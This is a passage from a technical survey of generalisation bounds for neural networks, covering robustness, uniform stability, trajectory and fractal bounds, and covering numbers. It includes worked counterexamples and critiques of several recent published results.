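Adding up the same inequality over the empty cells would bring √K back, since there are K − T of them. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoid this by noting that all training examples lie in occupied cells, so the shares n_i/n of the occupied cells sum to exactly 1. The total probability of the empty cells is then

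1 − Σ p_i = Σ (n_i/n − p_i),

where both sums run over the occupied cells only. The second inequality now limits the probability of all the empty cells together, using T terms. Writing τ = T ln(2K/δ)/n, this probability is at most √τ + 2τ.

The two parts give the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(f) ≤ v(S) + B ( (1 + √2) √τ + 2τ ), where τ = T ln(2K/δ) / n.

Here B need only be the largest loss of the trained model, not of every model in a class. This helps with losses such as the squared error, which may have no useful upper bound over the whole class. As in the original proof, the expected losses a_i may depend on the training set. This works here because the inequalities hold for all cells at once, so we can multiply them by any non-negative weights afterwards.

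For B = 1, the counting term is below 1 only if τ is below 0.106, which requires about 9.4 × ln(2K/δ) training examples per occupied cell.

A sharper version of the theorem replaces √T with the sum of √(n_i/n) over the occupied cells, which is smaller when the data are unevenly spread. If one cell holds 90% of the examples and 100 others hold 0.1% each, the sum is 4.1, while √T is 10.0. This version also weights each cell by the model's expected loss there. The weighting lowers the bound for an accurate model, but the expected loss cannot be computed from the training set. The smaller term, 2τ, can double.

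### When few cells are occupied

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that T stays small if the probabilities of the cells, sorted from largest to smallest, decrease exponentially. For example, if each cell is half as likely as the one before it, then by their formula a million examples occupy at most 25 cells with probability 95%, however many cells there are. With K = 10^784, T = 25 and n = 1,000,000, the counting term is 0.60, whereas the original term is about 10^389.

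Low-dimensional data have a similar effect. In their Lasso example, the inputs vary freely in p directions and hardly at all in the other d − p. With cells of width ν/2, T is then of order (2/ν)^(p+1), while K is of order (2/ν)^(d+1). The full dimension d is no longer in the exponent and enters only as a factor, through ln K. The bound doesn't require knowing in advance which p directions matter.

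The factor is still large. With p = 3, d = 784 and ν = 1/2, and ignoring constants, T is 256 and ln(2K/δ) is about 1,092. The counting term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 2.6 million.

### The experiments compare K with T

Kawaguchi and colleagues computed K and T for artificial data and for seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They formed cells in three ways:

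- a cover of the input space by cells of side 0.1;
- clustering, where they set aside most of the training images as unlabelled, and each unlabelled image defines the cell of all inputs closer to it than to any other;
- random projection, where a random matrix turns each image into three numbers, and the cells are regions of that three-dimensional space.

T was smaller than K in every case, usually by a wide margin, and the paper describes the improvement as near-exponential. But a smaller count does not guarantee a smaller bound, or one below 1, because T is multiplied by ln(2K/δ) and the constants are larger. The table gives the counting terms for MNIST with B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

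| Cells | n | K | Original counting term | New counting term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover, side 0.1 | 60,000 | 10^784 | 5 × 10^389 | above 1 if T is 4 or more |
| Clustering | 5,000 | 55,000 | 3.9 | above 1 if T is 37 or more |
| Random projection | 60,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 if T is 30 |

For the cover, ln K is about 1,805. The counting term is 0.91 with three occupied cells and 1.08 with four. Two handwritten digits rarely agree to within 0.1 in all 784 pixels, so T is probably close to 60,000, which makes the counting term about 3,700. This is far smaller than 10^389, but both bounds are vacuous. The inequality T < K is also uninformative here, because 60,000 images of random noise would satisfy it too.

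The factor ln K is not the only obstacle. Suppose we draw n + 1 examples. Each is equally likely to come last, so the probability that the last one falls in a cell containing none of the others equals the expected share of examples that are alone in their cells. If almost every training image is alone in its cell, almost every new image will fall in a cell with no training images, where neither the training loss nor v(S) limits the model's loss. A better inequality for the counts could not fix this, but larger cells could, although they would increase v(S).

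Clustering has the same problem. With 55,000 cells and 5,000 labelled images, the average cell holds 0.09 labelled images, so T is probably in the thousands, far above the 36 that the bound allows.

With random projection, fewer than 30 of the 100 cells contain images, so the counting term is small. But here the new term is three times as large as the original one, 0.16 against 0.05. At K = 100, the new theorem improves on the old one only if at most two cells are occupied. In general, the number of occupied cells T has to be below roughly K/(4 ln(2K/δ)).

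The total also includes v(S), which the experiments did not measure. It is the same in both bounds, so it does not affect the comparison, but it determines whether either bound is informative. If the cells ignore the labels, every cell that contains an image with its right label also contains the same image with a wrong one, so v(S) = 1 for the zero-one loss. Separate cells for each label raise K to 1,000 and T to as many as 300, for which the new counting term is 0.66. But if one projected region contains a correctly classified 3 and a correctly classified 8, the cell for that region and the label 3 also contains the image of the 8 paired with the label 3. The loss on that pair is 1, so v(S) is again 1. Such overlap is hard to avoid, because three random numbers per image are very unlikely to separate ten digits. Admitting only pairs that can really occur lowers v(S) only if the network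 makes no mistakes in the cells where it classified a training image correctly.

### Robustness cell by cell

Because v(S) is a maximum, it can be useless even for the classifier with the lowest achievable error. In 2025, Than, Phan and Vu found that when classes overlap, so that the same input can have different labels, the existing robustness bounds are vacuous for this classifier and so cannot converge to its true error.

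Suppose x is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and its label is 1 with probability 0.9 if x is above 0.5 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The best classifier predicts 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, and errs 10% of the time. Divide [0, 1] into 101 equal intervals, with a separate cell for each label in each interval. The middle interval contains the point 0.5, so in its cell for label 1 the classifier is right on examples above 0.5 and wrong on those below. Once that cell contains a training example, v(S) is 1. The bound on the error is then at least 1.1, however large n becomes.

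The remedy is to let each cell count in proportion to its data. In the proof of the robustness bound, v(S) only has to limit

Σ (n_i/n) a_i − L_S(f),

which is a weighted average, over the occupied cells, of the difference between the expected loss in the cell and the training loss in the cell. If v_i is the largest variation of the loss between a training example in cell i and any other point of that cell, we can use Σ (n_i/n) v_i in place of v(S). In the example only the middle interval has v_i = 1, and it holds about 1% of the data. With a million examples and the original counting term, the bound on the error is 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.13, and it tends to 0.10 if the intervals shrink slowly enough as n grows.

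Than, Phan and Vu proved that their local bounds are tighter than the earlier ones and converge to the true error of the best classifier. Two of the bounds were often non-vacuous for networks pretrained on ImageNet. The objection applies to the strict definition of robustness, though. Xu and Mannor's relaxed version allows exceptions, and it gives the same 0.13 in the example above if the examples in the middle interval count as the exceptions.

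Like v(S), the v_i depend on the loss at points outside the training set, so the training set alone does not determine the local bounds either. One can estimate the v_i from new labelled examples, but one could also use those examples to estimate the error directly.

Local robustness does protect against memorisation, because the v_i account for the model's dependence on the sample. For the memoriser, v_i = 1 in every occupied cell, so the local bound is at least 1, as it should be.

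Hou and colleagues, in a 2023 paper, used optimal transport for the same purpose. Imagine moving the probability of the true distribution until all of it sits on the training examples, with a share 1/n on each, and let W be the smallest average distance that this requires. If the loss of the trained model is c-Lipschitz, moving a unit of probability over a distance t changes its loss by at most c·t, so

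gap(f) ≤ c·W.

W does not depend on the model, so the inequality holds for every model at once, each with its own c. The Lipschitz constant accounts for the dependence on the sample, and it is infinite for the memoriser. Their bounds use local Lipschitz constants, so steepness matters only where probability has to move. The dimension affects the bound through W, which is at least the average distance to the nearest training input. For inputs uniform on a ten-dimensional cube and n = 1.28 million, that distance is 0.11 in the maximum norm, and any Lipschitz bound has to allow for it.

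In *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026) also begin with the complaint that most robustness-based bounds greatly exceed the actual error rates. They combine two properties that the memoriser lacks, local robustness and stability. Stability means that a small change to the training set changes the trained model only slightly.

### A bound without a robustness term

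Than and Phan, in the 2026 version of their paper, drop the robustness term altogether. Their bound requires only independent examples from one distribution, a bounded loss and a partition chosen without reference to the training set or the model. It is computable from the training error and the counts n_i. They fix K = 200 cells and choose the other constants so that the bound should hold with probability at least 95%. For the zero-one loss and any K, it then reads

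L(f) ≤ L_S(f) + √(3.22 û) + g

û = 0.52/n + 0.53 Σ (n_i/n)² + 1.07 √( 2 ln(200K) / n )

g = 2.41 √(ln(400K)) · Σ √n_i / n + 4T ln(400K)/n.

The term g limits the effect of random fluctuations in the counts. It follows from the sharper theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues when every expected loss is replaced by its largest possible value, 1, and it holds for any trained model. The term √(3.22 û) replaces v(S). It is supposed to limit how far the expected loss within the occupied cells exceeds the training loss, but it contains no property of the model.

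The memoriser satisfies all the stated assumptions, since the theorem explicitly allows a model that depends on the training set. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube, cut the cube into K = 1,000 slabs of equal volume, and draw n = 1,000,000 examples. About 1,000 fall in each slab. The formula gives

- training error: 0
- √(3.22 û): 0.14
- g: 0.33

The theorem therefore implies that, with probability at least 95%, the memoriser's error is at most about 0.46. Its true error is 1 for every training set, so the theorem is false as stated. If K grows like √n, as Than and Phan recommend, the claimed bound would tend to 0.

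The memoriser is artificial, but a realistic example leads to the same contradiction. Suppose someone gives each ImageNet image a random label out of 1,000 and trains a network until it fits these labels. The images and cells are the same as before, so the added terms are too. With almost no training errors, the network would have a certificate close to 26.5%, but its true error would be 99.9% because nobody can predict random labels on new images.

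### The step that fails

The error is in how the proof handles the term that replaced v(S). The proof averages over the training set with the trained model fixed at h, then averages over h. This is valid if the inner average includes only training sets that lead to h. The proof instead treats the examples in each cell as fresh, independent draws from that cell, and concludes that the expected training loss of h in cell i is a_i, its expected loss on new data.

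That is true if someone chose h before seeing the data. For the memoriser, fixing h reveals the training inputs, because they are the only inputs on which h is right. The expected training loss in the cell, given h, is therefore 0, while a_i is 1. According to the proof's intermediate result, in the example with 1,000 slabs, the difference between Σ (n_i/n) a_i and the training loss exceeds 0.04 with probability at most 4%, but for the memoriser the difference is always 1.

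This is the same mistake as applying Hoeffding's inequality to a trained model, but within each cell. Dividing the inputs into cells does not prevent it, because a model can memorise its examples within a cell as easily as in the whole space. The proof needs an additional term, such as v_i, a count of the models that training could have produced, or a stability constant.

If the model does not depend on the n examples, the theorem holds but is far weaker than necessary. The proof treats the total loss in a cell as one random quantity between 0 and n_i, which is why Σ (n_i/n)² appears. With only one cell, the sum is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Hoeffding's inequality treats each example separately and needs no cells. For a model that does not depend on the 1,281,167 ImageNet training images, it limits the gap to 0.11 percentage points with probability 95%.

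### What the ImageNet certificates establish

Than and Phan evaluate the formula for 30 networks that others had trained on ImageNet, the largest with 645 million parameters. They try three partitions, each of which assigns an image to the nearest of 200 centres. The formula adds 36.7 points to the training error with random centres in pixel space, 32.0 with random centres in the feature space of a pretrained ResNet-18, and 26.5 with centres computed by clustering the ImageNet validation images. The clustered partition is close to the best case, 200 cells with exactly equal counts, for which the formula adds 25.9.

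The added amount is the same for every network. Four of the 30 show the pattern, with certificates from the last partition.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.5% | 30.1% | 44.9% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 30.0% |

The last row is the vision transformer that Than and Phan use as their main example, with a certificate of 0.3 for an error of 0.2. In nine other rows, all for RegNets and vision transformers, the certificates for the two better partitions appear to be misplaced, since each equals the usual constant plus the training error of another network in the same family.

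The certificates exceed the test errors of all 30 networks. The true gaps between training and test error range from 3.1 to 16.9 points, so adding any constant above 16.9 points to the training errors would also have passed this check. But we know that the certificates exceed the test errors only because the test errors were measured, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same of a 31st network. The certificates also order the networks by training error alone. With the random centres in pixel space, ViT L 16 V1 gets a certificate of 40.1% and a RegNet with 645 million parameters gets 45.7%, although the RegNet has the lower test error, 13.9% against 20.3%.

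Than and Phan also report that one part of their theory, Σ a_i √(n_i/n), predicts the test error of six networks with a correlation of 0.986. They estimate both the local errors a_i and the test errors on the validation set, so the correlation is between an average error and a differently weighted sum of the same errors. The ratio of the two lies between 10.3 and 11.8 for all six networks.

The partition with the best certificates already uses the 50,000 validation images, though not their labels. If we also use the labels, and nobody tuned the network on those images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the true error only 0.55 percentage points above the validation error. For the vision transformer, that limit is 20.9%.

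## Stability to changes in the training set

Algorithmic robustness limits how much a trained model's loss changes when the test input moves within a cell. Uniform stability limits how much the loss at a fixed point changes when one training example is replaced and the model is retrained. A training procedure has uniform stability β if, for every training set S of n examples and every replacement of one example, the models trained on the original and modified sets have losses that differ by at most β at every point.

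### Robust but not stable

Kawaguchi and colleagues note that a procedure can be robust without being stable, or stable without being robust, and they give the Lasso as an example of the first. The Lasso is unstable when it has to choose between two almost interchangeable features. Suppose every label is 1 and all training inputs but one are (1, 1). The last input is (1, 0) in S and (0, 1) in S′. On S the first feature predicts every label, so the Lasso puts all the weight on it and returns (1 − λ/2, 0). On S′ it returns (0, 1 − λ/2). At the input (1, 0), the absolute error is λ/2 after training on S and 1 after training on S′. For λ = 0.1, β is therefore at least 0.95 however large n is. The Lasso is still robust here, because the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 11 on both training sets.

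Ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights instead, splits the weight almost equally between the two features on both training sets, and its β shrinks like 1/n. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function is stable, with β = 0, but it is not robust if that function alternates finely between right and wrong within every cell, because v(S) is then 1.

### A bound for one model needs no cover

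Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. To see how it limits the gap, draw one extra example z′ and let S_i be S with z_i replaced by z′. The model trained on S_i has not seen z_i, so its loss there has the same mean as the loss on new data. Writing f_S for the model trained on S, we get

E gap(f_S) = (1/n) Σ E[ ℓ(f_(S_i), z_i) − ℓ(f_S, z_i) ] ≤ β.

Each term compares two particular models at one point. It involves no maximum over a class of functions, so no covering number is needed. Removing z_i from the training set raises the memoriser's loss at z_i from 0 to 1, so its β is 1.

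For a guarantee that holds with high probability, suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. Replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most β and the training loss by at most β + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(f_S) ≤ β + (2βn + 1) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This is Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, up to the constants, which depend on whether one removes or replaces an example. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.037 if β = 1/n and 2.5 if β = 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that β is at least 1/√n in many common settings and prove a better bound for that range. Their *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) proves a bound in which β is multiplied only by logarithms. Bousquet and Klochkov (2019), in *Sharper Bounds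 for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shorten the proof and remove one of the logarithms, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) remove the last factor of ln n.

| Bound | Order of the gap, for a loss between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β √(n ln(1/δ)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √((β + 1/n) ln(1/δ)) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β ln(n) ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) |
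| Bousquet and Klochkov, 2019 | β ln(n) ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) |

The newest bound has a large constant. It limits the p-th moment of the gap, raised to the power 1/p, to at most 33pβ + √(2p/n). Converted to a probability statement with δ = 0.05 and β = 1/√n, it is 2.75 for n = 10,000 and 0.28 for n = 1,000,000. The 2002 bound is about 2.5 at both sizes and is the smaller of the two when n is below about 12,500.

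No bound that uses only β, n and the range of the loss can have a better order. For every β and every large enough n, Dewasurendra (2026) constructs a single learning problem in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*. For all δ down to about e^(−cn), where c is a constant, the gap in this problem exceeds a constant times β ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n), capped at the range of the loss, with probability at least δ. The learner has exponentially many random features unrelated to the label. Occasionally one of them is heavily lopsided in the training set, and the learner gives it a weight that grows with the imbalance. Changing one example shifts each weight by at most β, but a rare, very lopsided sample makes the weight, and the gap, much larger than β. A better guarantee for a particular optimiser has to use another of its properties, such as the curvature of its loss.

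### Why the guarantees are weak for neural networks

Uniform stability is a maximum over all training sets, including those with random labels, so β is at least as large as the expected generalisation gap under any distribution. A procedure that can fit random ImageNet labels perfectly still has a true error of 99.9% on them, so its β is at least 0.999. The stability bound for that procedure is therefore vacuous, even when it is trained only on correct labels.

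Proofs of stability for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, require strong conditions. For convex, smooth losses, Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that β is of order k/n after k steps of a fixed size. After several passes through the data, β is therefore small only if the steps are small. For non-convex losses, their theorem requires the k-th step size to be at most c/k, and the version used below also requires c < 1/G, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. A million steps of size c/k add up to only about 14c, so the weights can hardly move.

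Some models also predict well without being stable. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tracks how far apart two training runs drift when their data differ in one example. Each step multiplies the distance by at most a_t and adds at most b_t, and combining these effects over all steps gives an upper bound on the distance, called a certificate. Katende then considers linear regression with more weights than examples, where the smallest weights that fit the data exactly can still predict almost as well as possible, yet the certificate stays above a fixed level for a fixed fraction of training sets. Noisy labels are a simpler reason why a model that predicts well can be unstable. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a model fits all of them, its training error is 0 and its test error is typically at least 10%, so β cannot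 be much below 0.1 even when no model could do better on new data.

### Sets that depend on the data

The stability bound covers only the model that a fixed rule returns. An engineer who picks a checkpoint after inspecting the training run may be using an unstable rule, in which case they need a guarantee for every model the run visited. This set depends on the training data, so a uniform bound for a fixed class does not apply to it.

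Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, split training into two stages, the first of which uses S to produce a set of models H_S and the second of which picks a model from that set in any way at all. The sets are β-stable if, whenever S and S′ differ in one example, every model in H_S has a counterpart in H_(S′) whose loss is within β of its own at every point. A class fixed in advance has β = 0, and a set with a single member gives ordinary uniform stability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H_S satisfies

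gap(f) ≤ 2R + (1 + 2βn) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where R is a version of the Rademacher complexity. Two independent samples S and T take the place of one, and each random sign decides which of the two supplies the i-th training example. R therefore involves the sets H that training would produce on all of these mixtures.

This theorem covers procedures whose second stage is unstable. In distillation, for example, the first stage trains a large model on S, and the second picks any simpler model within a fixed supremum distance of it. If the large model changes by at most β, shifting the simpler model by the same amount gives the required counterpart, provided the simpler class allows such shifts.

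In bagging, which averages models trained on random subsamples of p examples, the number of possible base models enters R. The two samples together contain 2n examples, so there are at most (2n)^p possible base models, and the complexity term is 2√(2p ln(4n)/n) if the loss changes no faster than the prediction. For example, with n = 1,000,000, p = 100, a very large number of subsamples, and no base model weighted at more than twice its equal share, the gap is at most 0.65 with probability 90%, even if the base learner is completely unstable.

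R is impractical to compute for a training trajectory, because each of the 2^n mixtures would need its own training run. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a notion called random set stability. The definition compares two runs that make the same random choices, such as the order of batches, but differ in J training examples. Training is β-random-set-stable if, for any rule that picks a model from the first trajectory, such as the one with the largest gap, the second trajectory contains a model whose loss at any given point differs from that of the chosen model by at most βJ, on average over the random choices.

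### Combining stability with a cover

The main lemma of Tuci and colleagues divides the training set into blocks of J examples. If we swap one block for fresh examples, stability supplies a model on the new trajectory that is close to the worst model on the old one. The new trajectory is independent of the block we took out, so symmetrisation works as it does for a fixed class, but with only J examples. Averaging over the blocks gives

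E[ largest gap on the trajectory ] ≤ 2 E[R_J] + 2Jβ,

where R_J is the Rademacher complexity of the visited models on J fresh examples. With J = 1 and a single model, R_J is 0 and the lemma gives the ordinary stability bound up to a factor of 2. With a fixed class, β = 0 and J = n, it gives the classical bound.

Now let N be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the loss functions of the visited models. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the weights, a cover of the visited weights at radius ε/L provides such a cover. Massart's lemma turns the inequality into

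E[ largest gap ] ≤ 2ε + 2 E√( 2 ln N / J ) + 2Jβ.

The second term decreases as J grows, and the third increases. Choosing J = β^(−2/3) gives 2ε + β^(1/3) (2 + 2 E√(2 ln N)). If β is of order 1/n, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. The bound for a fixed class with a simple cover shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much. For a run that visits 500 models, with β = 1/n and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.25. For a list of 500 models fixed in advance it is 0.03, a value the trajectory bound reaches only at about 24 million examples.

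The value β = 1/n is optimistic. Tuci and colleagues prove random set stability by adding up the stability constants of all the iterates. Even for convex, smooth losses, this gives a β of order M²/n after M steps, where M² is 250,000 for 500 steps. For non-convex losses, they assume the shrinking step sizes used by Hardt, Recht and Singer.

### The information term that stability replaces

Earlier bounds for trajectories have the form √((C + I + ln(1/δ))/n), up to constants. C measures the size of the set the trajectory visits, for example by its metric entropy, and I measures how much that set depends on the data, usually by the total mutual information. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which dependence between the data and the trajectory increases the probability of any event involving both.

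The term I can grow in proportion to n. If every example takes one of two equally likely values and the trajectory reveals the whole training set, I equals n ln 2, and the bound is at least 0.83 for every n. For data with a continuous distribution, I can be infinite. Tuci and colleagues call the term intractable because evaluating it requires the distribution of trajectories over all possible training sets. Their bound replaces I with β, which one can try to estimate by retraining, but the bound limits only the mean of the largest gap and gives no guarantee for an individual run.

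### Fractal and topological estimates of the cover

Many papers estimate how quickly N grows as ε shrinks instead of counting balls directly. If the visited set has Minkowski (box-counting) dimension k, then ln N is about k ln(1/ε) at small radii. A theorem by Tuci and colleagues uses this estimate, with a factor of two to allow for slow convergence, at all radii below an unspecified threshold.

However, a real training run visits finitely many weight vectors, and a finite set has dimension 0. Taken literally, the theorem would then lose its complexity term and give the same bound on the gap for ten models as for a million. This is wrong for a fixed list of models, which is perfectly stable, because the largest gap can grow with the number of models. The theorem can therefore hold only for sets of positive dimension.

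Topological measures avoid this problem by working with the points at a finite resolution. Balls grown around each visited weight vector are separate at first, then merge into larger clusters as they expand. Persistent homology records the scales at which the clusters merge, and these scales are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight edges that connects all the points. The α-weighted lifetime sum E_α is the sum of these lengths, each raised to the power α.

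E_1 directly limits a covering number. Walk around the tree so as to pass along every edge twice, which takes a distance of 2E_1. If N of the points are pairwise more than s apart, a round trip through them is longer than Ns and no longer than the walk, so N < 2E_1/s. A largest packing is also a cover, so the covering number at radius s is at most 2E_1/s as well, if the points don't all fit in one ball. With s = 1/(2L√n), this is, up to an added 1, the quantity inside the logarithm in the lifetime-sum theorem of Tuci and colleagues, which therefore reads, for losses between 0 and 1,

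E[ largest gap ] ≤ β^(1/3) ( 4 + 2 E√( 2 ln(1 + 4L√n · E_1) ) ).

The number of visited models M is also a valid count, and it requires no geometry. The lifetime sum improves on it only if the average edge is shorter than about 1/(4L√n). For n = 50,000, the losses of neighbouring models would have to differ by less than about 0.001 on average.

The persistent-homology dimension of a set is the smallest α for which E_α stays bounded over all finite subsets of the set. For N points spread evenly over a k-dimensional set, the edges have length of order N^(−1/k), so E_α is of order N^(1 − α/k), which stays bounded once α reaches k. The dimension therefore equals k in such cases, and one can estimate it from samples of the trajectory.

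A fourth measure, positive magnitude, is an effective number of points. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* defines it as the sum of the positive weights w(a), where the weights satisfy Σ_b exp(−tρ(a, b)) w(b) = 1 for every point a and t is a scale. For two points at distance ρ, it is 2/(1 + exp(−tρ)), which rises from 1 when they nearly coincide to 2 when they are far apart.

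### Measured values of the trajectory bound

Tuci and colleagues tested their bound on a vision transformer for CIFAR-100 images and on GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, for MNIST digits converted into graphs. They trained each model to convergence, then trained it for 500 more steps on new data and recorded the largest difference between test and training error during those steps. To estimate β, they replaced 50 training examples, repeated the run and compared the two trajectories on 500 held-out points. They used ln 500, the logarithm of the number of steps, as the complexity term, so the values below involve no fractal or topological quantity. The table gives the runs with batches of 64 examples. The last column gives the minimum of the same formula over J. It is lower than the published values because those correspond to J between 50 and 250.

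| Model and learning rate | Estimated β | Largest gap | Published bound | Bound at the best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 10^(−4) | 0.00047 | 10.2% | 104% | 68% |
| Vision transformer, 10^(−5) | 0.00022 | 7.2% | 68% | 53% |
| GraphSAGE, 10^(−4) | 0.00026 | 5.5% | 76% | 56% |
| GraphSAGE, 10^(−5) | 0.00006 | 4.6% | 48% | 35% |

Most of these bounds are below 100%, but they are not valid guarantees, because the estimates of β are too low. Tuci and colleagues call the estimates optimistic because nobody can check every possible point, but they also appear to have averaged the disagreement over the held-out points instead of taking the maximum. With the zero-one loss, the difference between two models at one point is 0 or 1, so the maximum over 500 points would also be 0 or 1. The reported constants, multiplied by the 50 replaced examples, lie between 0.003 and 0.028, and each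 is a whole number of 500ths averaged over five runs.

An average over held-out points also leaves out the replaced examples, where a model that has memorised its training data changes most. The memoriser is wrong on every held-out point whichever 50 examples we replace, so this procedure would estimate its β as 0. The proof of the lemma uses the change in loss on the replaced block as well as on new data, so a better estimate would include the losses on the 50 replaced examples.

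A second experiment used 5,000 further steps and a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and training set sizes. E_1 tended to be larger for runs with a larger gap, and the slope of this relationship rose with n. Tuci and colleagues take this as strong support for their theorem, in which the gap is at most about n^(−1/3) times the square root of ln E_1 if β is of order 1/n. An upper bound is consistent with such a slope but does not imply it. The correlations were also weaker for larger n, especially for GraphSAGE.

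### Training at the edge of stability

In optimisation, stability has a third meaning. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies a small displacement in a direction of curvature h by |1 − ηh|, so it is unstable in that direction if h is above 2/η. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature of a neural network's training loss often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss continues to fall, a regime known as the edge of stability. In this regime G is at least about 2/η. The non-convex stability theorem requires the k-th step size to be below 1/(Gk), which is then at most about η/(2k). At step 1,000, this limit is at most about one two-thousandth of the step size actually used.

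Two runs with slightly different data can also move apart exponentially here, which rules out a small β for the final model. Set stability might still hold, because it requires only that some model on the second trajectory be close to the chosen one. But the known proofs of set stability for SGD rely on the stability of each iterate.

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, bound the gap over the set within which the weights keep moving once training has run for a long time, called the attractor. Let λ_k be the logarithm of the k-th largest stretching factor of one update, at its largest over the attractor and averaged over the random batches. Let j be the largest number for which λ_1 + … + λ_j is at least 0. The sharpness dimension is

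j + (λ_1 + … + λ_j) / |λ_(j+1)|.

For the values 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, j is 3 and the dimension is 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. This dimension is an upper bound on the Minkowski dimension of the attractor. The proof covers the attractor with small balls, which one update turns into ellipsoids, and counts how many even smaller balls are needed to cover each ellipsoid. Repeating this over many updates shows how the covering number grows as the radius shrinks.

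The resulting bound on the largest gap over the attractor contains the term 2√(4k ln(1/s)/n), where k is the sharpness dimension and s is a radius in weight space. It also contains the total mutual information divided by √n. A version in the appendix uses random set stability instead of the mutual information term. Both versions require the update rule to be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, so they don't cover the ReLU networks in some of the experiments.

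Tuci and colleagues report correlations with the gap but no values of the bound. On MNIST, for networks with 12,960 parameters trained with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension correlated with the gap better than the persistent-homology dimension, the lifetime sums or λ_1 alone. For networks with 278,800 parameters, the sharpness dimension had the highest overall rank correlation, but the persistent-homology dimension did slightly better when only one setting varied at a time. They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text using three optimisers. Versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations, while the largest curvature had a strongly negative one under AdamW.

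A rough calculation suggests that the bound is vacuous even for the smallest of these networks. With n = 60,000 and s = 0.01, the dimension term alone is below 1 only if the sharpness dimension is below about 800. A direction with zero curvature has a stretching factor of 1 and so adds 1 to the dimension. Most directions in these networks have close to zero curvature, so a network with 12,960 parameters probably has a sharpness dimension in the thousands.

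## Covering numbers of neural network classes

The bound for a fixed function class limits the generalisation gap in terms of a covering number, so applying it to neural networks requires a covering number for a class of networks. One way to get this is to limit the size of each weight and round the weights to a grid, which gives an entropy proportional to the number of parameters P. The other is to limit the norms of the weight matrices, which gives an entropy that depends on the size of the network only through logarithms.

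### Rounding the weights

We consider fully connected ReLU networks with D layers of weights, at most W units in any layer (counting the inputs), inputs in [0,1]^d, and weights and biases between −B and B, where B ≥ 1. The grid argument for classes with P parameters applies once we know Λ, a bound on how fast the output changes with the weights. To find Λ, we follow a rounding error through the layers.

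Suppose rounding changes every weight by at most t. Let m_j be a limit on the size of the activations in layer j, starting from m_0 = 1, and let e_j be a limit on their error. Each unit adds up at most W inputs and a bias, so

m_j ≤ (W + 1) B m_(j−1)

e_j ≤ W B e_(j−1) + (W + 1) t m_(j−1).

The next layer can amplify an existing error by a factor of WB, and it adds a new rounding error in proportion to the size of its inputs. After D layers the error is at most

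D (W + 1)^D B^(D−1) t,

which gives Λ = D (W + 1)^D B^(D−1). With weights between −B and B, the covering number in the supremum distance is then at most ⌈ΛB/ε⌉^P, which is of order ε^(−P).

For example, a network that separates even from odd MNIST digits, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, has 88,701 parameters. With B = 1 and the actual width of each layer, Λ is 3 × 785 × 101 × 101 = 2.4 × 10^7. At ε = 0.1 each parameter contributes ln(2.4 × 10^8) = 19.3, so the metric entropy is at most 1.71 million. With 60,000 images and a loss that changes no faster than the output, the one-radius bound on the generalisation gap is 0.2 + 3.8 = 4.0. Reducing it to 0.5 at this radius would take 9.5 million images.

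The cover is hardly better than counting the networks that a computer can store, where each 32-bit weight contributes 22 to the natural logarithm of the count. It is worse for deeper networks. With 60 layers of 100 units, the grid needs 409 binary digits after the point for every weight, so each weight contributes about 283.

One might suspect that the amplification factor (W + 1)^D is an artefact of a crude argument. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, show that it is not. For W and D of at least 60 and ε below 1/2, they prove that the metric entropy equals, up to constant factors,

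W² D ln( (W + 1)^D B^D / ε ).

The constant in the upper bound is 30. The proof of the lower bound uses part of the network to build piecewise linear functions of a single input with about W²D breakpoints. Each remaining layer then multiplies these functions by as much as B⌊W/2⌋, which spreads them far apart. The result holds for the average distance over the input cube as well as the supremum distance, so the functions differ on many inputs.

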